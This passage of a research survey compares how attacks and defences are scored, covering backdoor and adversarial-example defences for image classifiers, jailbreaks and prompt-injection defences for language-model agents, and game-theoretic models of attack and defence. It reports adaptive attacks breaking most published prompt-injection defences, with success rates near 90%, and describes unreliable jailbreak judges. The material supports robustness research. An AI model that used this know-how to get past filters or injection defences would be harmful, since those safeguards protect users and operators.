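If attacks succeed 10%, 20% and 60% of the time on three datasets, the mean is 30%. The three rates differ from the mean by 20, 10 and 30 percentage points, and the average of these differences, 20, is the score. A lower score means more consistent protection across the datasets.

Most defences varied considerably across datasets. Only TR, I-BAU and PDB had variation scores near zero, and none of them worked well on ImageNet. TR and I-BAU kept attack success low there but ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, and PDB failed to run. A defence can therefore have a low variation score and still be useless on one of the datasets.

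MADS also doesn't measure whether the ranking of defences changes. If attack success rose by 30 points against every defence on ImageNet, every score would be high but the ranking would stay the same, while two defences with very low scores could still swap places. The underlying figures are more useful for comparing rankings. The table gives them as percentages, averaged over attacks and architectures at a poisoning rate of 5%. A good defence combines low attack success with high accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

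| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | 13.2 | 46.4 | 58.9 | 30.5 |
| TR | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
| Scale-Up | 78.0 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 19.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
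| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |

On CIFAR-100, NAD, which retrains a poisoned model to erase the trigger, beats Metasift, which looks for a clean part of the training data, on both attack success and accuracy. On ImageNet, Metasift beats NAD on both. Across the eight defences, the rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.48 for attack success and exactly 0 for accuracy. Neither figure is precise with so few defences, but the CIFAR-100 ranking would have been a poor guide to the ImageNet ranking.

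The mix of attacks differs between the datasets because Abad and colleagues left out attacks that didn't work on ImageNet. This difference can't explain the swap in accuracy, which also appears without any attack. On clean data, Metasift left models with 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 70.9% on ImageNet, while NAD left them with 68.3% and 0.1%. Poorly suited settings are a more likely cause. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of them. Tuning each defence on each dataset might make the rankings more consistent across datasets.

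The poisoning rate also changes the order of the defences. On CIFAR-100, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20% increased attack success against Metasift from 8.3% to 68.3% but reduced attack success against TR from 26.7% to 17.5%. On ImageNet, attack success against Metasift never exceeded 1.4%, so the effect of the poisoning rate depends on the dataset.

Scores also vary by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success varied greatly between runs for more than half of the defences. Small differences in the table may therefore disappear in a second run, but the reversal between NAD and Metasift is far too large to attribute to chance.

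### When the attacker has the training data

A score can also depend on what the attacker knows about the dataset. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own training data will probably get a similar model, so adversarial examples should transfer better. An attacker with full access to the target needs no surrogate and gains little from the data. Access to the data can therefore move surrogate attacks up a ranking while giving full-access attacks little help.

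Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a separate review that preceded their tests of defended surrogates, compared published results by what the attacker knew. They collected 83 papers from 2022 onwards and narrowed them to 20. These are average error rates on undefended models, in percent:

| Dataset | Attack | Access to the target | Data used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BIA | none, uses a surrogate | other data | 47.19 |
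| CIFAR-10 | AEG | none, but knows the architecture | similar data | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AEG | none, uses a surrogate | target's training data | 92.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixle | queries | none | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | BIA | none, uses a surrogate | target's training data | 93.48 |
| ImageNet | BIA | full | target's training data | 97.82 |
| ImageNet | Pixle | queries | none | 98.5 |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training data is critical for surrogate attacks but matters little with full access. Their main evidence is BIA's low error rate on CIFAR-10, which comes from a custom model and which they call unreliable. The two AEG rows are more closely matched. On ResNet-18, the version with the target's training data caused an error rate of 97.3%, about 10 points higher than the version with similar data. But the version with similar data also had access to the exact architecture, so the data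 isn't the only difference.

The review has no comparable pair of ImageNet results with and without the training data. Three surrogate attacks that used the training data ranged from 72.4% to 93.48%, but they had different budgets and norms and did not all attack the same models. To find out whether the training data matters as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, someone would have to run the same attack on both datasets, changing only the data that trains the surrogate.

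## Attacks and defences for language models

It is easy to check whether an attack on an image classifier worked, because the label is either right or wrong. A language model produces text, and as an agent it may also send emails or delete files, so evaluators first have to decide what counts as success. They mostly study two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody other than the attacker.

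A model can simply refuse a jailbreak because the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is the victim and still wants the original task done. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often the injected task succeeds, and how often the user's task succeeds with and without an attack. A defence can rank first on one of these three measures and behind other defences on the rest.

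HarmBench, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, was an early attempt at a common test for jailbreaks. It has a fixed list of harmful requests and a classifier that judges the answers. The paper tested a set of attacks on each of a set of models and found no attack uniformly effective. Later studies have used the same requests and classifier to test newer attacks.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

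Image attacks normally have a perturbation budget measured by a norm. Text has no agreed equivalent, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can also shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Attackers can usually write whatever they like, so they are limited instead by the number of attempts, the available computing power and how much of the system's output they see. If two studies set these limits differently, their success rates are no more comparable than robust accuracies at different values of ε.

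For jailbreaks, a judge also has to decide whether each answer is harmful. The judge is usually a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with the majority votes of human raters on 596 answers. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful answers it flagged). Three chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

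The success rate that a judge reports, multiplied by its precision, gives the rate of harmful answers it caught. The true rate multiplied by recall gives the same thing, so

$$\frac{\text{reported success rate}}{\text{true success rate}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

For every 100 harmful answers in this set, the classifier would count about 117 successes and the least sensitive chat model about 7. This is one author's study of one set of answers, but the gap is far too wide to be sampling error.

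A judge's errors can change a ranking if they depend on the attack, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that they do. Attacks change the kind of text that judges grade, and on this text judges agreed with human labels no better than chance on average. Some of the reported gains of an attack called best-of-N may therefore be judging errors, especially since it produces many answers and so gives the judge many chances to mistake a harmless one for a harmful one. Changes that particular defences make to the text could also distort a ranking of defences, but the experiments did not cover them.

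Automated attacks can also exploit the scoring, raising their score without achieving their goal. Nasr and colleagues saw one do this, and they checked all their reported successes by hand. This is less of a problem for prompt injection, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the injected task.

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose that every attempt against defence D1 has a 5% chance of success, while D2 always fails on 20% of requests and never fails on the rest. With k independent attempts per request, the attack success rates are

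$$\mathrm{ASR}_{D1}(k)=1-0.95^k,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{D2}(k)=0.2.$$

D1 looks better after one attempt, at 5% against 20%, but much worse after 25, at 72% against 20%.

Nasr and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they invited more than 500 people to attack defended agents. In one test on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. But at least one participant succeeded in every test, so the success rate per test was 100%. The rate per submission also depends on who submits. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with a filter called PromptGuard than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, but participants varied widely in skill and effort, which may explain the difference.

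The judge that selects prompts within an attack can matter less when more attempts count. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used one judge inside the attack to pick the most promising prompt and another to score the final results. A more capable inner judge raised the success rate when only its top pick counted, but made almost no difference when success on any of 25 attempts counted. The final score still depends on the second judge, so the problem that Gao found remains.

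### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some add protective wording to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on a secret kept from the attacker. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, often in tests with static attacks. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with image defences, and used plenty of computing power. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

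MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, had one of the largest differences in success rate between static and adaptive attacks. Its creators reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools for tasks such as messaging and travel booking. An adaptive search reached 96%. Adaptive attacks also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, two defences against jailbreaks.

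MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious repeated actions. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with information about how it works.

These headline figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr's team tested many of them on different benchmarks. But on AgentDojo, they ran the same search against seven defences and four models, with up to 800 queries per case. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate of a static attack, followed by that of the search.

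| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 100 | 5 / 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 28 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 25 / 100 | 4 / 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 31 / 94 | 6 / 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 99 | 4 / 95 |
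| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 33 / 82 | 4 / 82 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 23 / 95 | 0 / 84 |

Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is not, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters.

The adaptive search weakened every defence and changed their ranking. On the three models other than GPT-5 Mini, it raised every attack success rate by at least 49 points. The rank correlation between the seven defences' order under static attack and their order under adaptive attack was 0.74 on Gemini, 0.34 on MetaSecAlign and 0.20 on Llama. On Llama, Model Armor rose from sixth place to second, while Prompt Sandwiching fell from third to last. The gaps between defences also remained; on Gemini, the best and worst were 28 points apart under both attacks.

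On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack scored 0% with or without a defence, so it could not rank the defences. The search scored from 47% to 81%. Spotlighting did best against it, just ahead of PIGuard, but let through 99% of attacks on each of the other models. These results come from about 80 cases per model, with one search per case. Nasr and colleagues say the search varies a lot from run to run, so small gaps may not be repeatable.

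PIGuard was the most robust defence on the other three models, but it made the agent much less useful. Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, 73% with Prompt Sandwiching and 74% with no defence. Nasr's team doubts that the filters would keep their advantage if they had to let through more harmless text.

When most defences fail nearly every time, it may make more sense to rank them by how much work they make the attacker do. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard required the most queries on three models, and MELON did on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude failed searches. Even the slower successes usually took only dozens of queries, which is little protection against an automated attacker.

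### A second comparison with a different order

He and colleagues tested seven existing defences and their own, RETA, on two smaller models. They used five static and six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The table gives the average success rate of each group of attacks, in percent.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
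| None | 33.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Spotlighting | 29.1 | 28.3 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 27.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 2.5 | 18.8 |
| DataSentinel | 23.4 | 27.9 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| MELON | 3.9 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 14.6 |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| RETA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Among the seven existing defences, PIGuard has the best static average on both models and the worst adaptive average on both. The rank correlation between the static and adaptive orders is 0.11 on Qwen and −0.07 on Llama, so the static order is almost no help in predicting the adaptive one. Changing the model affects the order much less, with a correlation between Qwen and Llama of 0.96 under static attacks and 0.72 under adaptive ones.

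PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON all had static averages below 4% on Qwen, but the most successful adaptive attack reached 50.0% against PIGuard, 30.0% against MELON and 25.0% against MetaSecAlign.

The static and adaptive columns come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable on them. This choice may affect the order of the scores as well as their level. The numbers are also small, so PIGuard's apparently worse result than no defence on Qwen, 81 successful attacks out of 240 instead of 77, could easily be chance. Attacks succeeded 30 times against MetaSecAlign, which is clearly fewer.

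The attacks in this study were probably weaker than the search in Nasr's study. The version by He allowed 200 queries per case instead of 800, and it succeeded on 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen. This may explain why some defences did little worse against adaptive attacks. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, scored about the same under both kinds of attack. With a larger query budget, the adaptive scores might rise towards those in Nasr's table.

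RETA has the lowest average attack success on both models, but under adaptive attack on Qwen it also completes the user's task least often, 55.8% of the time compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. RETA's scores come from its creators' own tests, and most of the defences that Nasr's team broke had also done well when their creators tested them.

PIGuard ranks differently in the two studies even when both use adaptive attacks. It did best on three of the four models in Nasr's study but worst of the existing defences in He's. PIGuard nearly halved Gemini's success on ordinary tasks, but Qwen completed slightly more of them with PIGuard (63.9%) than without it (61.9%). A stricter filter should block more injections and more harmless material, so the two teams may have run PIGuard at different levels of strictness. The models and cases also differed. Running PIGuard at several levels on the same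 cases would show how much strictness matters.

Both studies leave out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside material. In many AgentDojo cases, an injection can't succeed against them because it arrives after the plan is fixed. But planning in advance suits only some tasks, so these defences might rank first on attack success alone and do badly when usefulness also counts.

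### Which attack comes first

Among the adaptive attacks in He's study, the genetic search based on Nasr's had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all 18 combinations of model and defence, including those with no defence. It looks like a stable leader of the kind AttackBench found among image attacks.

The search may have been helped by its higher query limit, which was 200 per case, compared with 80 for two of the other attacks. AutoInject, which could make 260, came second in six of the nine comparisons on Qwen. Giving every attack the same number of queries would show whether the search leads because of its method or its query limit.

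The static attacks had no such leader. ChatInject had the highest success rate on undefended Qwen, at 46.2%, but only 0.2% against PromptGuard. ToolKnowledge, another static attack, fell from 41.9% to 31.2%. Static attacks use fixed text, so they cannot change when a filter detects them, as adaptive attacks can.

### Prompts tuned on one model and used on another

Attackers often reuse a prompt that worked on another model. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues reported that "adversarial triggers", text that a program tunes on one model and attackers add to harmful requests, transfer well between models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested this on 13 open models by measuring how much each trigger increased the share of harmful answers.

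The triggers worked on only some models. For the six whose developers had used preference optimisation (training on which of several answers people prefer) to make them safer, the average increase was close to zero. Triggers tuned on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat did not work on the other. Two other attack methods transferred just as unevenly. Meade's team got similar results to Zou's when they repeated part of the original experiment, so they attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models.

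A trigger can fail to transfer even when the transfer loss, in the sense used for attack settings, is small. Triggers tuned directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised the share of harmful answers by only 4.0 points on average, and two of the three had no effect, so triggers tuned on another model could not do much worse. Results on models like this mainly show that the model resists this type of attack, whichever model the trigger comes from.

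Models that developers had made safer only by fine-tuning them on example answers were much easier to attack. Within 100 steps, tuning the attack usually raised their share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, but it had no effect on two preference-optimised models. The training method can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked as quickly on a small model that Meade's team trained with preference optimisation as on its fine-tuned counterpart.

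On the models that were easier to attack, triggers transferred better between requests than between models. Triggers tuned on 25 requests also worked on new ones, including requests about quite different subjects. Meade and colleagues claim only that this method doesn't reliably find triggers that transfer to the resistant models, not that no such triggers exist. They limited each search to 24 hours. Their judge counted toxic text as harmful even if it didn't answer the request.

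### One scale for attackers and targets

Some models may be harder to attack than others even though triggers transfer unevenly, so a stable ranking is still possible. Panfilov and colleagues provide the best evidence for such a ranking. They had 22 language models try to jailbreak 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals would not affect the comparison. Each attacker used up to four methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the team kept the highest success rate for each pair.

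More capable models were generally better at both attacking and resisting attacks. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score on that test and t the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the predicted attack success rate follows

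$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\delta+b.$$

The median curve has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On this curve, an attacker that scores 60% on the test would succeed 65% of the time against a target that scores 40%. If their scores were swapped, the attacker would succeed 10% of the time, and if their scores were equal, 31%. A curve that Panfilov's team fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also came close to the results on newer models from Google and OpenAI, which the team had left out of the fit.

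The team uses the median curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass them. Participants in Nasr's competition still broke every defended agent, including some based on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast assumes one attacker of fixed ability, while the competition let many people try repeatedly and tested prompt injections instead of jailbreaks.

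If the same k and b applied to every target, attackers and targets would each have a single order. The equation can also be tested. Suppose attacker A succeeds 80% of the time on target X and 50% on target Y, while attacker B succeeds 50% of the time on X. A's odds fall from 4 to 1 between the two targets. If the equation holds, B's odds must fall by the same factor, from 1 to 1/4, a success rate of 20% on Y.

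If B instead succeeded 35% of the time on Y, the equation would be wrong, but A would still be the stronger attacker on both targets. If B succeeded 65% of the time, B would be the stronger attacker on Y and A would be stronger only on the other target. A reversal too large to be chance is inconsistent with any single scale of strength, whatever test is used to measure capability.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest, possibly because they had unusually heavy safety training, which a test of general capability would not measure. They could still have a fixed place on a scale that measured robustness directly, so this is not a reversal.

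The ranking of attack methods, however, did change with the target. With equal numbers of queries, PAIR and TAP did better overall than Crescendo and PAP, but Crescendo and PAP did better on the more robust targets. The main curves don't show this reversal because they use only the best method for each pair of attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues also gave each target its own values of k and b. If k differs between two targets, the one that is more robust against a weak attacker may be less robust against a strong attacker.

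Prompt-injection tests by He show clear reversals in which defence does better, depending on the attack. On the same 420 cases with Qwen, ChatInject succeeded once against PromptGuard and 19 times against MetaSecAlign, while ToolKnowledge succeeded 131 times against PromptGuard and 12 times against MetaSecAlign. PromptGuard is better against ChatInject but far worse against ToolKnowledge, so no single scale fits both results.

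Adaptive attacks also produced a reversal. On the same 40 cases, the TAP attack succeeded 3 times against DataSentinel and 11 times against MELON, while AutoInject succeeded 17 times against DataSentinel and 7 times against MELON. With so few cases, this is weaker evidence than the static example.

The two studies' results may differ because they compared different things. Panfilov's attackers were all language models using a few similar methods, so they may have differed mainly in skill. The defences in He's study work in different ways, and each attack can be more effective against some than others. Fitting the curves to Panfilov's data separately for each method and counting the reversals would test this further, by showing whether the single scale holds for the full set of results or only for the best result in each pair.

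## Attack and defence as a game

PromptGuard defended better than MetaSecAlign against one static prompt injection but worse against another. Game theory studies contests like this, where each side's best choice depends on the other's, and shows which kinds of ranking must exist and which might not.

### Best responses and equilibria

The defender chooses a classifier h. The attacker chooses a perturbation rule φ, which moves each input x with label y to a new input φ(x, y) within distance ε of x. The payoff is the error rate,

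$$R(h,\varphi)=\Pr[h(\varphi(x,y))\neq y],$$

which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

A best response is the best choice against a fixed opponent. The attacker's best response to a classifier h is the rule that causes the most errors. The resulting error rate is the classifier's adversarial risk, which equals one minus its true robust accuracy. The defender's best response to a rule φ is the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the altered inputs. In a pure equilibrium, a single classifier and a single rule are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing alone.

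Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always have won by showing the other side. But if both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can improve their odds by changing strategy. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose probabilities instead of single moves.

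Every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a mixed equilibrium, and linear programming can find it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) uses this method for one classification game. But the sets of classifiers and perturbation rules are usually infinite, so one has to prove separately that an equilibrium exists.

### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that no deterministic classifier is the best defence against every attack when there are two classes and the attacker is penalised for changing inputs.

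Without that penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist. Suppose that each input is a single number. Class −1 follows a bell curve centred on −2 and class +1 follows one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common, so the best boundary is at 0 and the error rate is 2.3%. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can raise the error rate to 6.7% by moving every input half a unit towards the other class. The best boundary is still 0, so neither side has a reason to change.

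Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial because the attacker moves many inputs for no benefit. Some are too far from the boundary to cross it, and others are errors already. They therefore subtract a penalty, so that the attacker maximises

$$R(h,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker changes or the average distance moved. It can represent limited computing power or the risk of detection. The budget ε still applies. With the penalty on the share of inputs changed, Pinot and colleagues argue as follows:

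1. Take any classifier and the attacker's best response to it. A new error is worth 1 and a change costs λ, which is less. The attacker therefore changes every correctly classified input that the budget can carry across the boundary, and no others.
2. Look at the strip on the +1 side that lies within ε of the boundary. The attacker moves every class +1 input out of this strip and moves none into it.
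3. The class −1 inputs in the strip are errors already, so the attacker leaves them there.
4. After the attack, the strip contains only class −1 inputs, but the classifier still labels it +1. The defender would do better to label it −1.
5. The classifier is therefore not a best response to the attack that harms it most. This holds for every classifier, so there is no pure equilibrium.

In the bell-curve example, the strip from 0 to 0.5 originally holds 4.4% of class +1 and 1.7% of class −1. After the attack, it holds none of class +1 and about 6.1% of class −1, because the attacker has also moved the 4.4% of class −1 between −0.5 and 0 across the boundary. The argument is similar when distance is penalised, except that the attacker moves inputs only as far as the boundary.

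Because the game has no pure equilibrium, no defence is best against every attack. A classifier that was would also be best against the attack that harms it most, and the two would form a pure equilibrium. No attack can be best against every classifier either, because it would form a pure equilibrium with the defender's best response to it. In adversarial training, the best attack therefore changes once the model has learned to resist the old one. One deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case risk, since that doesn't require it to be best against each attack.

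The proof also depends on the data, because step 4 requires class −1 inputs in the strip. Pinot and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that inputs of both classes can occur anywhere. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, some classifier makes no errors under any allowed attack and is therefore dominant. With few exceptions, the images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't exclude a dominant defence for them, though existing defences are far from dominant.

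(The proof also assumes that the classifier uses both labels. If one class is so common that always predicting it is optimal, the attacker has no boundary to push inputs across, and a pure equilibrium exists.)

### Two classifiers and a coin

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise. They begin with an example small enough to work through by hand. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers:

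- f₁ answers +1 below −1/2 and −1 elsewhere.
- f₂ answers +1 above 1/2 and −1 elsewhere.

Each classifier gets a quarter of the unaltered inputs wrong and all of them wrong under attack, which is an adversarial risk of 1. Against f₁, the attacker moves the class −1 inputs from 0 to −1, where f₁ outputs +1, and moves the class +1 inputs to 0, where f₁ outputs −1. Against f₂, the attacker moves the class −1 inputs to 1 instead.

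Now suppose that the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The class +1 inputs still fail, because both classifiers answer −1 at 0. But moving a class −1 input to −1 fools only f₁, and moving it to 1 fools only f₂, so the attack on these inputs works half the time. The adversarial risk of the mixture is

$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

If the defender knows that the attacker always moves class −1 inputs to 1, it does better to use f₁ every time, which classifies all of those inputs correctly and lowers the error rate to 1/2. The attacker can prevent this by also tossing a coin, to decide whether to send each class −1 input to −1 or 1. Then f₁, f₂ and every mixture of them have an error rate of 3/4, and neither side gains by changing strategy.

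This is an equilibrium only if the defender has no other classifiers. One that always answers −1 has a risk of 1/2 whatever the attacker does. No classifier can guarantee less, because the attacker can move every class +1 input to 0 and leave the class −1 inputs there, which makes the classes identical. Always answering −1 and moving everything to 0 form a pure equilibrium, so with a wider choice of classifiers the defender has no need of the coin. (The winning classifier is useless in practice, since it gets half of the unaltered inputs wrong.)

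### Who moves first

The example also shows how the result depends on who commits first, when the defender is limited to f₁ and f₂:

| Side that commits first | Its choice | Error rate after the other side responds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | one classifier | 1 |
| Defender | the coin toss | 3/4 |
| Attacker | the best fixed rule | 1/2 |
| Attacker | the coin toss | 3/4 |

Moving last is an advantage unless the opponent randomises. In general,

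$$\sup_{\varphi}\inf_{h}R(h,\varphi)\;\le\;\inf_{h}\sup_{\varphi}R(h,\varphi).$$

The attacker may commit before seeing the defence, as with a static attack or one built to transfer to unknown models, or the defender may commit first and the attacker adapt. Meunier and colleagues prove that the expected loss under optimal play is the same in both cases if both players may randomise, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

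Pinot and colleagues conclude that the inequality is always strict in their deterministic game, so an attack meant for any classifier must be weaker than one made for a particular classifier. This conclusion requires the further assumption that the attacker and the defender can each reach their best value. Without it, the two sides of the inequality could be equal even though no pure equilibrium exists.

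Most evaluations let the attacker see the defence before choosing an attack. Each defence then has a single worst-case score, its adversarial risk, so the defences can always be ranked. In the example, always answering −1 ranks first with a risk of 1/2, the coin toss is second with 3/4, and f₁ and f₂ tie for last with 1. This ranking is specific to one dataset and one threat model, because changing the inputs or the attacker's budget changes the scores.

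Attacks need not have such an order. Sending class −1 inputs to −1 causes an error rate of 1 on f₁ and 1/2 on f₂, while sending them to 1 does the reverse. Attacks can be ordered by the error rate each causes after the defender's best response. Against these two classifiers, both fixed rules then score 1/2 and the random attack scores 3/4. This score is useful to an attacker who must commit in advance, but it ranks the random attack first even when the defence is known to be f₁, where sending the inputs to −1 causes a higher error rate.

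### Cycles

If neither side commits to a strategy, best responses can cycle. For example, the defender starts with f₁, the attacker sends class −1 inputs to −1, the defender switches to f₂, the attacker sends those inputs to 1, and the defender returns to f₁. The latest attack or defence in such a cycle is not progress over earlier ones.

Published scores contain such cycles, including some in Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 results. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against Gowal's (2021) adversarially trained model. A defender facing AutoAttack would switch to Lee and Kim's purifier, which is 7 points more accurate under that attack. The attacker would then switch to PGD, and the defender would return to Gowal's model, which is 10 points more accurate under PGD.

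The static prompt injections that He and colleagues ran on Qwen form another cycle, though one link is weak:

1. Against PromptGuard, the attacker prefers ToolKnowledge to ChatInject.
2. Against ToolKnowledge, the defender prefers MetaSecAlign.
3. Against MetaSecAlign, the attacker prefers ChatInject, but its lead of 19 successes to 12 could be chance.
4. Against ChatInject, the defender prefers PromptGuard again.

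These cycles exist only when the attacker has to pick one attack from the table. An attacker who knows the defence can run them all and keep the best result, as in the worst-case score. But the attacker in Meunier's example can't combine the two rules against the coin toss, because one input can't be at both −1 and 1.

A different kind of cycle can appear when researchers compare attacks two at a time and count the defences on which each does better. These success rates, in percent, are invented:

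| Attack | Defence D1 | Defence D2 | Defence D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Attack A beats attack B on two of the three defences, B beats attack C on two, and C beats A on two. The attacks have a clear order on each defence, but counting pairwise wins across the defences gives no overall order.

AttackBench's scores for five ℓ2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models contain no such cycle. Ranking the attacks by wins gives the order APGDt, DDN, ALMA, APGD and FAB, and no attack loses to one below it, although APGDt and ALMA tie. Ranking them by average score gives a different order. ALMA beats APGD on three of the five models, but its average is 17 points lower. Five attacks on five models are too few to show how common cycles are.

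### Does randomising help the defender?

Pinot and colleagues also prove that, against their penalised attacker, a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. The defender takes the original classifier, finds the best response to the attack on it, and uses that second classifier a small share of the time. An attack that fools the original often fails on the second classifier. The second classifier is vulnerable to some new attacks, but they work only when the defender happens to use it.

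They built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 from two networks. The first was adversarially trained and used 80% of the time, and the second was trained on adversarial examples against the first. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the mixture kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 or 3 points.

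Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists for two classes if the attacker has a budget but pays no penalty, and if the defender may use any classifier at all. The defender then has an optimal deterministic classifier. (The attacker in their version may still split inputs at the same point between several destinations.)

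Their result also gives the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can have. If the two classes are equally common, it is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

Computing D means pairing each input of one class with an input of the other so that as many pairs as possible are within 2ε of each other. D is the share of pairs that are still farther apart. The attacker can move both members of a close pair to their midpoint, where no classifier can tell them apart. In Meunier's example every pair is within 2ε, so D is 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2, the same as for always answering −1. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends such limits to more than two classes and to losses such as cross-entropy. These limits depend on the data and the threat model, but not on any particular defence.

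Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, explain much of the disagreement by looking at which classifiers the defender can use. They consider the usual attacker without a penalty. For each input, take the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool with a separate change for each member, and subtract the largest share that a single change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap. The mixture's risk is then

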